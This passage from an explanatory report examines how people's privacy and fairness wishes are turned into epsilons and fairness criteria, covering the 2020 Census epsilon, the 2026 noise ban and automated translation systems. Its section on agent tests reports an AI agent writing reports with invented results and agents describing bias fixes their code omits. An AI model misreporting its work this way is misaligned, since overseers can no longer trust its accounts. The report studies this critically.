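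Opinions on the privacy unit were similar. Six specialists thought it very important for the public, and one called it the one technical thing they would like everybody to understand. Two thought it too complex. The specialists agreed more widely that the public does not need to know which mechanism adds the noise.

The team proposes a label with two layers, a short summary for everyone and technical details for those who want them. Most of the specialists they interviewed liked the idea, but the label is aimed mainly at technical users, and the team has yet to test it. We know from the interviews what specialists think the public should know, but not whether the public would understand it.

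### From slider positions to an epsilon

Yang and Al-Masri (2025), in *Democratizing Differential Privacy*, go further and let the public's priorities determine epsilon. Users of their system rate the importance of privacy and of accuracy from 1 to 5 and the sensitivity of the data from 1 to 3, and indicate whether legal compliance matters. The system converts these inputs into weights and picks one of five epsilons: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. It uses TOPSIS, a standard formula for ranking options on several criteria at once. The formula compares each option with an imaginary best option, which combines the best values on every criterion, and with an imaginary worst one. If D⁺ is the distance to the best and D⁻ the distance to the worst, the option's score is

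D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

and the highest score wins.

Suppose one of the lender's customers sets privacy to 4 and accuracy to 2. If we ignore the other two inputs, the weights are 2/3 for privacy and 1/3 for accuracy. The paper does not give the values its system compares, so the lender has to choose some. It could measure privacy by epsilon and accuracy by the average error, which for Laplace noise is proportional to 1/ε. Lower values are better for both.

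The formula puts the criteria on a common scale by dividing each criterion's values by the square root of the sum of their squares. It then multiplies the results by the weights. For ε = 0.5, this gives 0.122 for privacy and 0.065 for error. The best values among the five options are 0.024 and 0.016, and the worst are 0.487 and 0.324. D⁺ is therefore 0.109, D⁻ is 0.448, and the score is 0.80. This is the highest score in the middle column of the table, so the customer gets an epsilon of 0.5.

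| ε | Score if accuracy is measured by average error | Score if accuracy rises in proportion to ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | **0.67** |
| 0.5 | **0.80** | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The last column uses a cruder measure, in which accuracy rises in step with epsilon. The same slider positions then select an epsilon of 0.1, so the lender adds five times as much noise. An engineer's choice of measure, which the customer never sees, has changed the result even though the customer's priorities are the same.

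The sliders also offer less choice than they seem to. If the lender measures accuracy by average error, no combination of the two sliders can select an epsilon of 0.1, 1.5 or 2. If accuracy rises in proportion to epsilon, rating privacy even slightly above accuracy selects 0.1, rating accuracy even slightly above privacy selects 2, and equal ratings produce a five-way tie. In either case, someone who rates both at 5 gets the same result as someone who rates both at 1, because only the ratio of the two ratings affects the result.

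Yang and Al-Masri tried their system on electricity data from 200 households, using three invented users. The user who put privacy first got an epsilon of 0.1, with an average error of 83.2 kWh, and the user who put accuracy first got 2, with an error of 3.3 kWh. The paper describes the first user's result as having 3.6 times as much noise, but the errors differ by a factor of 25. The privacy unit is also unclear. The data contain a reading every ten minutes. If an epsilon of 0.1 covers only one reading, it adds up to 14.4 over a day.

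A 4 on the privacy slider could mean that the customer fears a particular person, dislikes data collection in general, or values privacy more than accuracy. None of these is a tolerance for risk, because the slider does not show what could happen or how likely it is.

### Tolerances that people can state

People can say who should not see their data. Their answers help the lender choose between local and central noise and show where encryption or access controls are also needed, but they do not determine epsilon. People can also accept or refuse a stated chance of a specific harm, and more of them refuse as the chance rises. Meisenbacher and colleagues report the same pattern from earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, in which people were less willing to share text when the stated risk of misuse was higher.

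The lender could build on this by showing each customer several sets of odds, in random order, and noting the odds at which they begin to refuse. Someone who would accept 70 revealing reports out of 100, but no more, has in effect chosen an epsilon of about 1 for a single published count. Repeating some of the questions with a different harm or a different picture would show whether the customer's limit depends on how the question is asked.

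There is no good evidence that people can choose an epsilon directly, or choose a level of noise that they would still want if it were presented differently. No one in these studies was asked to set a limit for many releases over several years, which is what a lender with a privacy budget needs. Specialists would have to work out that limit, δ and the privacy unit from customers' answers, then convert the result back into odds so that customers can check it.

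## How did the US Census Bureau set epsilon, and what came of it?

The US Census Bureau chose an epsilon for data on the whole population, 331 million people in 2020. Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's answers, but it sets no numerical limit. Census users want accurate figures for areas as small as a city block, because state officials draw voting districts from them and tribes and local governments use them to plan services. In June 2021 the Bureau settled on an epsilon of 17.14 for its records about people. Five years later the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method.

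### Why the Bureau turned to differential privacy

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between records from different places. Its researchers later tested the 2010 census's protections by reconstructing individual records from the published tables, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, and matching them against commercial databases. They correctly named about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

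The privacy researcher Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau tried several replacements and chose differential privacy because it kept the figures more useful than the other methods that stopped this attack. Differential privacy also let the Bureau publish the code and the settings, whereas it had to keep the details of swapping secret.

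### From 4.0 to 17.14

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, chose epsilon. Before it did, staff released five sets of demonstration data, each made by running the 2010 census through the new system, so that users could compare the results with the 2010 figures they already had.

| Release | ε for people | ε for housing units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
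| Four sets, October 2019 to November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Fifth set, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final decision, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau never intended to use 4.0 for the real census. According to its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, staff had tuned the early sets for privacy and held the budget roughly constant so users could see the effect of each improvement to the algorithm.

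Under the Voting Rights Act, a court may have to decide whether a redistricting map gives a minority a fair chance to elect its preferred candidates, which depends on the group's share of the population. For redistricting, the Bureau required the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people to be within five percentage points of the share in the original census records at least 95% of the time. In a town of 500 where 260 residents (52%) are Hispanic, the published share should almost always be between 47% and 57%.

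Staff carried out more than 600 test runs, and the committee chose 10.3 for the April data, which met the redistricting criteria in full. These criteria may explain the rise from 4.0 to 10.3, but they cannot explain the further rise to 17.14, which followed users' comments on the April data. The Census Bureau (2021) listed the comments and its responses:

| What users reported | What the Bureau changed |
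|---|---|
| Counts for tribal areas had become less accurate | How the algorithm groups areas |
| Errors differed between large and small places, and between diverse and homogeneous ones | How the software corrects the noisy counts |
| Race and ethnicity figures were not accurate enough | More budget for these figures |
| Counts for towns and neighbourhoods were not accurate enough | The grouping of areas, and more budget |
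| Occupancy rates were not accurate enough | More budget for housing units |

The Bureau refused a request for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks, because no working privacy system could provide it.

All of these comments asked for more accuracy, and the Bureau had an accuracy target to check them against. Its announcement gave no such target for privacy, such as the largest share of people whom an attacker may identify. Methods that derive epsilon from harm start with a limit of that kind. The Bureau instead worked out how much accuracy users needed, improved the algorithm where it could, and accepted the epsilon still needed to reach that accuracy.

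### How the Bureau divided the budget

The algorithm, called TopDown, starts with tables for the whole nation and works down to single blocks, adding noise at every level. The final settings divided the budget for people as follows:

| Level | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% |
| States | 35.1% |
| Counties | 10.9% |
| Tracts (typically about 4,000 people) | 16.8% |
| Block groups (usually 600 to 3,000 people) | 30.6% |
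| Blocks | 4.0% |

The Bureau then divided each level's share among several tables, ranging from the total population to a full breakdown by race, ethnicity, voting age and type of residence, which has 2,016 cells. Most of the budget it added after April went to the tables for total population and race by ethnicity, for block groups and larger areas.

Blocks get a small share of epsilon because their counts are small and therefore revealing. Mapmakers usually add many blocks together, which cancels some of the errors but not all of them. If a town consists of 100 blocks, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 3, the noise in the town's total has a standard deviation of 30. If the software can assemble the same town from four larger areas with equally noisy counts, the standard deviation is only 6. Many towns and tribal areas cut across the standard hierarchy, so the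 Bureau regrouped blocks to build these places from fewer pieces, which makes their counts more accurate without increasing epsilon.

The noise can also make a count negative, or make the blocks in a county add up to more people than the county has. The Bureau corrected such results afterwards, but the correction introduces a bias. For example, if a true count is zero, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the software replaces negative results with zero, the published count will average about 0.8. Across thousands of empty cells, this adds many people who don't exist, and the software has to subtract them from larger counts to keep the totals right. The published counts therefore overstate small groups and understate large ones.

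The Bureau added no noise to the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, or the number and type of shared residences, such as prisons and dormitories, in each block. The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. Epsilon does not cover what these exact figures reveal.

### Why 17.14 comes with a delta

The Bureau used Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, instead of Laplace noise because it was publishing many tables. If an agency divides a fixed budget equally among 100 counts that all include the same person, the Laplace noise in each count has to be 100 times as large as it would be for a single count, while Gaussian noise has to be only 10 times as large.

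Gaussian noise, however, cannot satisfy the original definition with any finite epsilon, because very unlikely results can shift an outsider's odds without limit. The Bureau therefore kept its accounts in ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. For a single count, ρ is 1/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the values for separate releases add up. The total for people was 2.56. A simple formula converts ρ to an epsilon:

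ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this conversion gives an epsilon of 17.9, and a more exact one gives the official figure of 17.14. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the same noise would have an epsilon of about 12.5, but that δ is far too large for a population of 331 million.

The total of 19.61 slightly overstates the combined budget because the Bureau converted ρ to epsilon separately for people and housing units, then added the results. Adding the two values of ρ before converting gives about 17.4.

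The Bureau described the increase in epsilon after April as exponential, and the factor e^ε rose more than 900-fold for the data on people. But if delta and the division of the budget stayed the same, the noise shrank by only about a third.

### Too noisy, or not private enough?

The early demonstration data made many users fear that the final figures would be unusable, according to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method, but the case ended in 2021 without stopping it, and states across the country used the noisy data to draw their districts.

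The Bureau replied that the census contains larger errors anyway, since its staff miss some people and count others twice. It compared these errors with the noise in the April data:

| Average error in total population | From ordinary census mistakes | From the noise |
|---|---|---|
| County | 960 people | 5 people |
| Block | 6 people | 3 people |

This is a convincing answer for counties. It is weaker for blocks, because an error of three people matters a great deal in a block of six. The comparison also covers only total population, while many complaints concerned racial and ethnic groups. And the noise adds to the other errors rather than replacing them.

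Steven Ruggles, a historical demographer at the University of Minnesota, doubted that the Bureau needed the method. He and his colleague David Van Riper argued that most of the matches in the Bureau's attack on the 2010 data could have occurred by chance. If an attacker guesses that a 40-year-old woman lives in a block with hundreds of residents, the guess may well be right. Chance explains matches for common combinations of age and sex, but it is a less persuasive explanation for matches to people who differ from most of their neighbours, such as the only Asian resident of a block.

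Ruggles also said that an epsilon as high as the Bureau's protects very little. This is compatible with the complaint that the data are too noisy. The total budget is too large to give a strong guarantee, but blocks receive only 4% of it, so their figures can be unreliable.

On paper, an epsilon of 17.14 lets an outsider's odds rise by a factor of about 28 million. The Bureau's reply was that this worst-case figure overstates the practical risk, partly because the budget is spread over many tables and places. The Gaussian noise makes it possible to check this. Suppose an outsider knows every other record in the census and considers two versions of the last one equally likely. The outsider's best guess is then right with a probability of at most about

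Φ(√(ρ/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With ρ = 2.56, the result is 87%, and with the April settings it would have been about 77%. If the outsider already knows which block group a person lives in and is choosing between two blocks, only the block tables help. They account for a ρ of about 0.10, so the best guess is right only 59% of the time.

The Bureau is therefore right that 17.14 makes the risk look worse than it is. But tables at every level include race, so the limit for a person's race could be close to 87%, though a real attacker would know much less than this imaginary one. Still, race and ethnicity are among the answers some people most want to keep private, and the Bureau gave them extra budget because users needed them to be accurate.

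### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to the statistics they publish. Under the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), they should protect people by "coarsening", which means rounding figures, combining categories or giving ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order does not change Title 13, so the Census Bureau still has to keep answers confidential.

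The department says its priority is accurate and objective information. A spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. At a statistics conference in August, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said the order was meant to make clear that the Bureau will publish "more or less what it's collected" (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). Another argument for the order is that users can see when a figure is rounded or missing, but not how much noise has changed it. Brookings' *What's the noise?* notes that supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

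Transparency is the better of these arguments, because rounding causes errors too. Rounding to the nearest ten moves a count by 2.5 on average, not much less than the average error of three people in the April block data. Rounding can also reveal a fact with certainty. Suppose the Bureau rounds a town's population to the nearest five, and an outsider knows of 1,002 residents but is unsure about one more person. A published figure of 1,000 means the person does not live there, and 1,005 means they do. To prevent this, the Bureau has to round more heavily or publish fewer figures.

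The Census Bureau also cannot go back to the protection it used in 2010, because its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise and rules out both. Hart reports that, as an exception, the Bureau can still round numbers up or down at random for some products if its policy committee approves, but not for the 2030 census.

### What the Bureau can no longer publish

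Accounts of the August conference differ. Hart, who runs the non-profit Data Foundation, reports that Bureau leaders said they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which relies on attendees' notes, reports that officials conceded the Bureau will no longer be able to publish some data it has released in the past. Both can be true, because a survey can continue with fewer tables. The Bureau itself says it may publish less data and less detail, especially for small areas and small groups, but it does not list what it will stop publishing.

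The Association of Public Data Users gives examples of what could be at risk in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Schools use the number of children of each age for planning, but the Bureau might publish only five- or ten-year age groups. Even county figures could be difficult to publish in Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. The association opposes the order and says that even critics of the 2020 method are worried about it. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

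The Bureau has described the effects on its main products:

| Product | Expected change |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | Gradual move to permitted methods, complete by 2029 |
| 2030 census | New demonstration data in mid-2027 |
| County Business Patterns | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to withholding figures |
| Employment data that use state records | Noise continues until the Bureau and the states revise agreements that require it |

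Data that the Bureau had already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, the largest regular survey of the US population. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had not set a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still assessing the order's effects. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the delay. The Bureau released the estimates on October 29, and Census State Data Centers (2026) shared an analysis that described them as the survey's first release under the new policy.

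The one-year estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, so they provide little information about the places most at risk. Five-year estimates cover much smaller areas. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the next set in January 2027. That set will only partly test the new policy because, according to Hart, the first five-year file to comply fully is not due until 2029.

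For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to use public comments on its demonstration data to make decisions in 2028. It may have less data to protect by then, because a rule that the Trump administration proposed in September would remove the questions on race and ethnicity from the census, according to *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader* (Schneider, 2026). Without the answers to those questions, the Bureau could no longer apply its 2021 redistricting target. But a new administration could revoke the rule before the count.

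At the August conference, Hart argued that the Bureau had presented its choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a policy decision. The new order explicitly prioritizes accuracy but does not specify how much disclosure risk is acceptable. The Bureau has not yet explained how it will measure that risk without an epsilon.

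## How well do automated systems translate words into settings?

The Census Bureau took 20 months and more than 600 test runs to settle on an epsilon. Few organisations can devote that much time and effort, so researchers have built software that turns a short request in ordinary language into formal settings. Some systems look phrases up in a fixed list, while others ask a language model to interpret the request.

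### From phrases to a policy tuple

FAIRPLAI, the framework by Sanchez and colleagues, translates fairness and privacy together and stores the result as a policy tuple, in which F stands for the fairness criterion and M for the performance requirement. Stakeholders choose from a fixed vocabulary:

| Phrase | Setting |
|---|---|
| "Equal outcomes across groups" | Demographic parity |
| "Equal error rates" | Equalized odds |
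| "Equal opportunity for qualified individuals" | Equal opportunity |
| "Strict", "moderate" or "lenient" fairness | Δ of up to 0.03, 0.05 or 0.1 |
| "Very strong" privacy | ε from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| "Strong" privacy | ε between 0.5 and 1 |
| "Moderate" privacy | ε between 1 and 3 |
| "At least 80% accuracy" | M = 80% accuracy |

If a stakeholder leaves something out, the system fills in a default. The paper does not list the defaults, so people who mention only fairness cannot tell which epsilon they will get.

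The lender's regulator said that approval rates should not differ much between the groups and that published figures should not expose any customer. Neither phrase is on the list. Somebody has to reword the request, perhaps as "equal outcomes across groups, moderate, with strong privacy and at least 80% accuracy". FAIRPLAI then records

F = demographic parity, Δ = 0.05, 0.5 < ε < 1, M = 80% accuracy

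By this point the system has trained a family of models with different epsilons and fairness constraints, which Sanchez and colleagues call the privacy-fairness frontier. It picks the most accurate model that meets the limits, then uses fixed templates to translate the settings back into words. The regulator reads that approval rates "will differ by no more than five percentage points", and that an observer "cannot confidently tell" whether the training data included any particular person. Finally, the system stores the tuple, the models that met the limits, and the reason for the choice, so an auditor can check them.

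The rewording changed the request in three ways. "Not differ much" became five points only because somebody picked "moderate" over "strict". The regulator was worried about published figures, but this epsilon applies to training the model and adds no noise to the lender's annual statistics. Accuracy is also a poor substitute for the managers' demand for no more bad loans. The lender's current model is right about 80% of applicants, and it would be equally accurate if it approved 60 more repayers and 60 more defaulters.

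The tuple also cannot record legal exceptions that allow a lender to use the protected characteristics it lists. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) describes one such exception, in which rules against money laundering justify using those characteristics.

The privacy bands don't fit the epsilons at which Sanchez and colleagues trained their models, which were 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. The first two count as "very strong", and the other three fall into no band. An epsilon of 1 is left out because "strong" ends just below it and "moderate" starts just above it, yet they used that value to test whether the chosen models met their requirements. The regulator who asked for "strong" privacy would find no model in that band.

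The privacy template is vague as well. At ε = 1, an observer who starts out undecided can become up to 73% sure. The stakeholder should judge whether 73% counts as confident, and could if the template included the number.

Comparing models also weakens the privacy guarantee. If stakeholders see results from five models trained on the same people, one at each epsilon, the guarantees add up to an epsilon of 16.6, whichever model they choose.

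### What the 86% score measures

Sanchez and colleagues tested the translation in both directions. They wrote requests in the system's vocabulary and checked whether the resulting tuple matched the intended one. The system got the criterion right in 96% of cases, the disparity limit in 89%, epsilon in 94% and the performance requirement in 96%. It got all four right in 86%. In the other direction, participants saw a tuple and picked the matching explanation from several options, and 91% of their answers were correct.

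The element-by-element results imply that errors often occurred together in the same request. They add up to 25 errors per 100 requests, but only 14 requests in 100 failed, so a failed request had nearly two wrong elements on average.

The most common confusion was different for each of the five datasets:

- "strict" and "moderate" fairness
- equalized odds and equal opportunity
- "strong" and "very strong" privacy
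- percentages and percentage points
- demographic parity and equalized odds

Some of these mistakes matter much more than others. Confusing "strict" with "moderate" moves the disparity limit by two points. Confusing demographic parity with equalized odds can change whether a model passes, since the lender's model satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 18 points. Mixing up percentage points and percent changes how large a gap is allowed. If the lender approves 56% of group A, a limit of five percentage points lets it approve as few as 51% of group B, while a limit of 5% of group A's rate requires at least 53.2%.

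A fixed list should translate its own phrases correctly every time, but the paper does not explain where the errors came from. It also does not give the number of requests or participants.

The bigger problem is that the "intended" setting was whatever the list assigned to the phrase. If an applicant said "equal outcomes" but meant equal outcomes among people with similar incomes, FAIRPLAI would record demographic parity, and the test would count this as a success. The score measures how consistently the system applies its list, not whether it records what people mean. People often want something that no such list contains, as Luo and colleagues found in their credit studies. The test of explanations has a similar weakness, because a participant can match "five percentage points" to Δ = 0.05 without knowing what demographic parity requires.

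A better test would start with sentences that people wrote freely. The system would translate each person's sentences into a criterion. That person would then see the results of two models, only one of which met the criterion, and say which came closer to what they had asked for.

The results for the finished models are also hard to interpret. The paper reports accuracy in a chart that compares ordinary models with fair and private ones, and again in a table of the models that FAIRPLAI selected at ε = 1:

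| Dataset | Ordinary model (chart) | Fair and private model (chart) | Selected model (table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80% | 51% | 82% |
| Student performance | 89% | 57% | 77% |
| HIV trial | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Diabetes | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| COMPAS | 76% | 69% | 76% |

For the Adult dataset, the two accuracy figures for fair and private models differ by 31 points. The lower one is worse than the result of predicting a low income for everybody, which is right about 76% of the time. The higher one beats the ordinary model, which is surprising for a method that adds noise. The reported disparities are also inconsistent, since the table gives a gap of four points for Adult, while another chart shows gaps of 16 to 22 points at every epsilon. Perhaps the charts average over several types of model, or leave out the fairness constraints in some cases, but the paper does not reconcile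 the figures.

According to the table, the selected models met their requirements on three of the five datasets. The diabetes model missed both its fairness and accuracy targets. The student model had a gap of six points, above its limit of five, but this failure may be due to chance. The dataset describes at most 649 students, and even if the researchers had tested the model on all of them, the standard error of the gap could have been about four points.

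### Letting a language model suggest the criterion

A language model can at least read requests that are not on a list. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a web application built around one. The user uploads a dataset, and the software calculates statistics about it. The language model then recommends which attributes to treat as sensitive, what to predict, which fairness metric to use and how to reduce bias. Users can accept or replace each suggestion. They also set the disparity limit, and the system searches for an accurate model that comes close to it.

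Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent on the Adult dataset and on records of about 27,000 law students, where the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. They tried five language models, two training methods and two criteria, demographic parity and equalized odds. With a limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, all 40 resulting models had disparities between 0.041 and 0.060. Accuracy was 82% to 85% on Adult and about 90% on the law school data, with one exception at 72.5%.

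But 23 of the 40 models had a disparity above 0.05. FairAgent treats the limit as a target, with a margin on either side, whereas a regulator who says "no more than five points" means a maximum. A lender could allow for this by entering 0.04. The law school accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because about 89% of students pass in widely used versions of that dataset. A model that predicts success for everybody would be almost as accurate and have no disparity.

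These experiments show that the software can steer a model towards a given number, but they do not test the translation, because Dai and colleagues chose the criteria and the limit themselves. Nobody checked whether the metric the language model suggested matched what a user wanted.

FairAgent relies on users to correct bad suggestions, but there is evidence that even experts seldom would. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. Participants followed it in 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance would give 50%. Asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and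 only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The trial did not include fairness metrics, but choosing one is a similar decision because several options are usually defensible. Untrained stakeholders would probably find a suggestion even harder to resist than these specialists did. If a lender's records show that users accepted the suggested criterion, that is weak evidence that they wanted it. A system could reduce this influence by asking users to describe an acceptable result before it suggests a criterion.

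### Tests with free text

Researchers have also tested what AI agents do with a vague request for fairness. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents that write and run machine-learning code to build a model that detects skin cancer in photographs. They gave each agent four versions of the instructions and ran each version seven times. The table shows how many of the programs from one agent, AIDE, measured fairness across skin tones and tried to improve it.

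| Instruction | Programs that acted on fairness |
|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | 0 of 7 |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | 0 of 7 |
| Minimise a named gap between light and dark skin | 3 of 7 |
| The same, with suggested techniques | 7 of 7 |

When told only to be fair, AIDE wrote programs that did not read the column recording skin tone. The second agent, MLZero, did respond to that instruction, but it wrongly balanced the diagnoses, giving more weight to the rarer one regardless of skin tone. With the most detailed instruction, only two of MLZero's seven programs gave more weight to under-represented skin tones.

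Acting on the instruction did not make the results fairer. For the darkest skin, the models were often little better than guessing, and giving more weight to a few uninformative examples could not change that. A program written by experts, trained on a cleaned version of the same data, was both fairer and more accurate. Some of AIDE's runs finished without a working program, but the agent wrote a report with invented results anyway. Richter and colleagues had to repair the software before continuing. Both agents ran on language models from 2025, mainly GPT-4.1, so newer ones may do better.

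The agents in *LLM-based Code Evaluation for Fairness* had clearer goals, such as reducing disparity under equalized odds. Some still planned to use a metric that did not fit the task. Others described a way to reduce bias but left it out of the code, or included it and then measured only accuracy. In one case the code used two fairness metrics although the plan had named none. A stakeholder who reads only the agent's explanation can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the code does about fairness.

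Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, ran a larger test with newer models on a different part of the translation. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and job training, where past decisions affect the recorded outcomes. Suppose that 60% of families of a certain kind would be reported again if the agency did nothing, but only 20% if it helped. If the agency has helped three quarters of them, the recorded rate is 30%. A model trained on all the records would rank these families as safer than others with a 40% risk whom the agency rarely helps. To decide whom to help, the agency needs the 60% figure. It can estimate this by training a model only on families who received no help, provided that they resemble the others once the model takes the recorded facts into account.

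This matters for fairness because every criterion that uses true outcomes, such as equal opportunity, depends on what the lender or agency counts as the outcome. The table shows how often the models' code estimated the right quantity. Zhang and Coston collected 9,240 responses from 11 models. They used one of those models, Claude Opus 4.8, to grade the responses and checked a sample of its grades by hand.

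| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data only | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Task and data only | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, almost always chose correctly without a formula once the prompt explained in ordinary language what the intervention does and when staff would use the predictions. Stakeholders can often provide this information, although they may not realise that it matters. The high score for job training without such an explanation may have arisen because the models had seen that dataset in their training data, as it is famous in research on causal inference.

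Without the explanation, 57% of the newer models' responses on child welfare mentioned the problem but did not solve it in the code. Most of these responses warned that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without intervention. The warning helps someone who reads the whole response, but an official who receives only the finished model would not see it.

Zhang and Coston's experiment had a right answer because they had defined what each agency needed to know. A request such as "treat the groups equally" may have several right answers, depending on who says it. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about letting a language model judge what is fair in the stakeholder's place. The researchers gave language models the same questions about dividing goods that 150 people had answered. In one question, a treasure worth $236 is divided among four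 pirates, and one pirate receives items they value at $73. That share is more than a quarter of the total, so it meets a criterion called proportionality. It still fails a stricter one, envy-freeness, if the pirate would prefer somebody else's share.

Each model gave the same answer as the corresponding person 55% to 67% of the time. People disagree with one another, so no model could have matched them all, but the models also consistently favoured stricter criteria than people did. The wording of the question mattered too. When the question was whether a share was acceptable, the models whose reasoning the researchers examined mostly compared it with an equal share or with what others had received, but their reasoning focused on their own gain when the question was whether they wanted to swap. A language model that sets a disparity limit on behalf of applicants might therefore choose a stricter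 limit than they would, and rephrasing the question might change its choice.

No published test appears to cover the whole translation from a stakeholder's own sentence to the criterion they meant. There is even less evidence on privacy. *DPrivBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell if an algorithm satisfies a stated guarantee. This is useful for checking an engineer's work, but it does not involve choosing an epsilon.

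Language models may be more reliable at translating results back into words, as long as other software does the arithmetic. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), a language model made a calculation error when it worked directly from a dataset about students. The paper's proposed system calculates the disparities first and gives the language model only the results to describe. Because the model receives no raw records, this also avoids a privacy risk that the lender's epsilon does not cover.

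### Strict privacy can hide a disparity

FAIRPLAI's vocabulary lets a stakeholder ask for strict fairness and very strong privacy as if they were independent. But an outside auditor who sees only noisy counts may be unable to tell whether the lender keeps to its disparity limit. Laplace noise on a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε people. In a group of n people, this shifts the selection rate by

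√2 / (ε × n)

The table compares this with the ordinary sampling error for a selection rate near 50%, in percentage points.

| Group size | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise at ε = 1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

For a group of 50, a five-point limit is meaningless at ε = 0.1 because the privacy noise alone is usually larger than the limit. At ε = 1, the sampling error is larger than the noise, so weakening privacy further would help little. In general, the noise is larger than the sampling error when ε is below about 2.8/√n, which is 0.4 for a group of 50 and 0.09 for a group of 1,000.

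The acceptable amount of noise in an audit also depends on the fairness criterion. If only 15 of the 50 people would repay, noise at ε = 1 shifts their true positive rate by about 9 points, compared with 2.8 points for the whole group's selection rate. An epsilon that works for demographic parity may therefore be too small for equal opportunity. Repeated audits increase the noise further. If the same 50 customers appear in ten annual audits and the total budget is 1, each audit gets an epsilon of 0.1, and the noise in the selection rate is back to 28 points.

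The lender's own staff can avoid the problem by measuring disparity on the true data, but the regulator then has to trust them. Combining small groups or several years of decisions would reduce the noise but could hide a disparity that affects only one group or one year.

Local noise can conceal a disparity in another way. Suppose each applicant reports their group truthfully with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise names the other group. With two groups of equal size, the gap between the reported groups is the true gap multiplied by

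(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the lender's 18-point gap in approval rates would look like 8.3 points, and at ε = 0.1 it would look like 0.9 points, which is within even a strict limit. An auditor who knows ε can undo the shrinkage by dividing by the same factor. But at ε = 0.1 this means multiplying the observed gap by 20, which also multiplies any sampling error by 20.

### How private training affects groups

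Epsilon can also change the disparity itself. The standard method of private training calculates how each record would adjust the model, caps the size of each adjustment and adds noise to the total. Suppose the cap is one unit, the noise has a standard deviation of 25, and the data covers 950 people from one group and 50 from another. The standard deviation is then less than 3% of the larger group's maximum total adjustment but half of the smaller group's. The model can therefore learn much less about the smaller group, even though the formal guarantee is the same for everyone.

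FAIRPLAI's experiments only partly fit this explanation. As epsilon rose from 0.1 to 10, weakening privacy, the gap in selection rates fell from 24 to 7 points on COMPAS and from 10 to 2 on the student data. The gap stayed between 16 and 22 points on Adult, stayed low on the diabetes data and followed no clear pattern in the HIV trial. Yet FAIRPLAI reports in its summary that disparities shrank on average as privacy became stronger, which is the opposite of the trend on COMPAS and the student data.

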